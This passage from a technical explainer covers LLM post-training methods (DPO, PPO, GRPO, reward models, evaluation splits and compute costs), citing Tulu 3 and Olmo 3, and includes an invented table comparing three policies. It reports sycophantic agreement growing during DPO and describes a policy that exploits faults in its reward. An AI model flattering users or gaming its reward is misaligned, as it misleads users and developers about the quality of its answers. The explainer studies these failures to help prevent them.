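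Softened labels can't correct a consistent bias, because the reward model will make wrong predictions with high confidence. Offline training doesn't prevent the problem either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Its developers labelled half of the preference pairs by a rule that a response from a 32-billion-parameter model is better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with users to please them, more than doubled during the DPO stage and persisted through later reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs labelled by a GPT model produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs labelled by the rule.

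Repairing the reward therefore helps more than changing the training method. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. The usual reward checks whether a query returns the right rows, but a wrong query can do so by luck. For example, a search for customers in Paris correctly answers a question about customers in France if every French customer in the test database lives in Paris. The researchers used expert-verified training data and reshaped the reward. Their model exceeded the human score of 92.96% on BIRD, a benchmark on which leading general models score in the mid-80s.

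Microsoft (2026) advises developers who use reinforcement fine-tuning to test the grader on varied, real inputs and to begin with 10 to 100 examples. If the grader is still biased, the developer can keep training short and use a judge without that bias to choose among saved versions of the model. New human judgements of the current policy's responses would make further rounds safer, as Wolf and colleagues found with their simulated judge.

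### How to check the choice

The test set should contain only prompts that appear in no training pair, so the developer has to divide the data by prompt. If each prompt has several pairs, dividing by pair leaves most test prompts in the training data. For example, four responses to one prompt form six pairs. If the developer holds out a random 10% of all pairs, the prompt of a held-out pair is absent from training only if the other five pairs are held out too, a 1 in 100,000 chance.

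Near-duplicates cause the same problem. For all stages of fine-tuning, *Olmo 3* (2025) removed training examples that contained at least half of a test item's runs of eight tokens. If each word counts as one token, "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" has four such runs. A training question that ends in "scarf" instead shares three of them, so the filter removes it. "What lifts claret from a knitted sweater?" shares none and stays in. Finding such paraphrases requires searching by meaning, for example with embeddings, and reading some examples by hand.

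The developer then needs one set of new prompts of the same kind and another from a different domain. If the developer uses scores on these sets to choose the settings, a further set should stay untouched until the end. Tests of unrelated skills are also useful, because training can damage those skills. In *ACLArena* (2026), a distillation method called SDFT raised a model's score on a search task from 25.0 to 38.0 but lowered its score for following instructions from 84.8 to 53.6.

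The developer should use both the training reward and an independent judge to score the responses to every prompt set, including the training prompts. They should also measure the KL divergence on new responses throughout.

Small differences between models' scores mean little because results vary when the same model is evaluated again. *Olmo 3* evaluated 14 models three times each and found a typical standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 0.25 on MATH. If two models are evaluated once each, a lead of less than about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval is within ordinary noise. Retraining the models would add more variation. Evaluation also took 10% to 20% of the computing budget while the researchers developed their recipe.

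In the following invented example, three policies are trained on questions about stained clothes, but the developer wants good advice about stained furniture. The judge score is the percentage of 500 replies that an independent judge accepts, and the reward also runs from 0 to 100.

| | Before training | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: training prompts | 50 | 54 | 70 | 88 |
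| Reward: new questions about clothes | 50 | 53 | 67 | 86 |
| Judge: training prompts | 50 | 52 | 70 | 57 |
| Judge: new questions about clothes | 50 | 51 | 66 | 55 |
| Judge: furniture | 42 | 46 | 54 | 41 |
| Gap in judge score, clothes to furniture | 8 | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 2 | 14 | 60 |

Policy A has the smallest gap, policy B the best advice about furniture, and policy C the highest reward. The developer should choose B.

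Policy A's KL divergence of 2 suggests that it has hardly changed. Its four-point gain on furniture is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Longer training or a higher learning rate might help.

Policy B's acceptance rate rose by 20 points on the training prompts, 16 on new questions about clothes and 12 on furniture. The gap between clothes and furniture grew only because the policy improved more on clothes. The next thing to try would be including furniture examples in the SFT stage.

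Policy C has over-optimised. Its gain in reward carried over almost completely to new questions, so over-fitting to the training prompts is not the main problem. But the judge accepts far fewer of C's replies than of B's, even on the training prompts. The developer should test earlier saved versions of C, since quality may have peaked before training ended, and read C's highest-scoring replies to find the fault in the reward that it exploits.

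### What the methods cost

*Tulu 3* compared PPO and DPO on the same prompts, using a reward model trained on the DPO pairs. PPO's average score was slightly lower, although it used 14 times as many server-hours (about 28 hours on two servers, compared with about 4 hours on one for DPO). Online training usually does better than this, but the reward model was not tuned, and the paper suggests that PPO could improve with more work.

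The final runs also show the downside of adding reinforcement learning after DPO. In this stage, a program checks the model's answers to mathematics problems and its responses to precise instructions.

| Final run | Hours | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8 billion parameters | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Reward model, 8 billion | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 billion | 65 | 8 | 520 |
| DPO, 70 billion | 19 | 64 | 1,216 |
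| Reinforcement learning, 70 billion | 60 | 48 | 2,880 |

The released models were saved before the reinforcement learning runs ended, so the useful part took somewhat less compute. On the smaller model, this stage raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. On the larger model, the average rose from 75.9 to 76.0.

Measured sampling times are much longer than a count of arithmetic operations would predict, because a model generates text one token at a time, which uses the hardware poorly. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts one pass through the network to generate a token and the equivalent of about three to train on it. By that count, sampling would add only a third to the computation for an update, or two thirds if the developer discards half the responses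 because all the answers in their group were right or all were wrong.

Long tasks require even more computing. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) shows figures from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI. The median response took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model takes many turns. The talk also includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

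Memory use depends on how many models have to be loaded at once. PPO needs four, according to Lambert's textbook: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. DPO normally needs the policy and the reference model. Because DPO's responses are fixed, *Tulu 3* computed the reference probabilities once and stored them, so that only the policy stayed in memory. GRPO needs no value model, and *RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) reports that it used 38% less peak memory than PPO.

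PPO's value model can still be worth the extra computing. Across more than 1,200 training runs, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Critic or Not to Critic* that PPO generally did better than GRPO when each update used few responses, but GRPO caught up as the number grew. For agents doing long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led at 128 responses per update and GRPO had caught up by 2,048, though these were single runs. When updates use few responses, the value model can reduce sampling enough to make up for the computing needed to train it. When they use many, GRPO can match PPO with less computing.

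AI preference labels need not come from the most expensive model. In *Tulu 3*, DPO on labels from each of five language models gave average benchmark scores between 56.6 and 57.3. Models with similar averages might still differ in ways that people would notice, such as how much they flatter users.

Offline DPO is simple to run but still needs tuning, because bad settings can leave a model worse than it was before training. *Tulu 3* reports early tests on UltraFeedback that began with a model averaging 55.7. Of eleven configurations of DPO, two DPO variants and PPO, only two beat the starting model. The best was a DPO variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. It scored 57.3 after one pass through the data but 53.4 after three passes with the same settings. With a smaller $\beta$ and three passes, it scored 46.8.

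### What published recipes do

Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 both use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. One reason to combine such stages, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that responses from other sources can teach a model behaviour it would not reliably produce itself, while training on its own responses corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

The DPO stage of Tulu 3 is offline but includes some responses from the model being trained. On the same prompts, pairs with one response from the SFT model gave better results than pairs written entirely by other models. This agrees with the experiments by Tang and colleagues.

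The researchers also tested whether DPO should reuse the prompts from SFT. With 100,000 prompts, new ones gave slightly better results than reused ones from the same sources. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, reused ones alone did better than a mixture of new and reused ones. The best overall dataset for each model combined both, so avoiding reuse seems to matter little.

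Reinforcement learning worked better after DPO than directly after SFT. In *Tulu 3*, both starting points could reach the same reward on the GSM8K training problems, but the run from the SFT model drifted further from its starting model and usually did worse on test problems. Weaker KL penalties also tended to lower the average score over all benchmarks, even though a program checked the answers. *Olmo 3* also reports larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO.

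For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the researchers built DPO pairs from a strong model's responses and much worse ones. Further training to imitate the strong responses had made the model worse, but training it to prefer them to the worse ones improved it. This supports the idea that lowering the probability of rejected responses, as DPO does, has a benefit that imitation lacks. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained with DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then with a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty.

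The scores of the 32-billion-parameter version show what each stage changed:

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

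DPO improved chat but slightly weakened instruction following. Reinforcement learning then greatly improved instruction following, and training for more than three times as long brought large further gains in mathematics too. Over the same period, the chat gain from DPO disappeared entirely. A developer who cares about several domains should therefore test the model in all of them after each stage and may prefer an earlier version.

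Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, published in August 2026, examines GRPO after SFT in a controlled comparison on structured outputs. It concludes that room for improvement is not enough by itself to make GRPO worthwhile. One possible reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt on which every sampled response fails. Before starting a full run, a developer can sample responses to a few hundred prompts and count how many prompts produce both successes and failures.

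Newer recipes often train several specialists and then combine them into one model. In his talk, Lambert traces this approach to MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model, and lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that use it. Developers start from a shared SFT model and train a separate teacher for each domain, using SFT and reinforcement learning. A single student then learns from all the teachers through on-policy distillation, in which the student generates responses and is trained to favour the tokens to which the teachers assign higher probability. This uses fresh samples without needing a new reward for each one.

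*ACLArena* reports that a version of this method, MMOPD, strengthened several skills while preserving performance across domains better than the alternatives. SFT was still necessary as a first step. When reinforcement learning was applied to search tasks without SFT, the model produced fewer answers in a valid format and more that were cut off.
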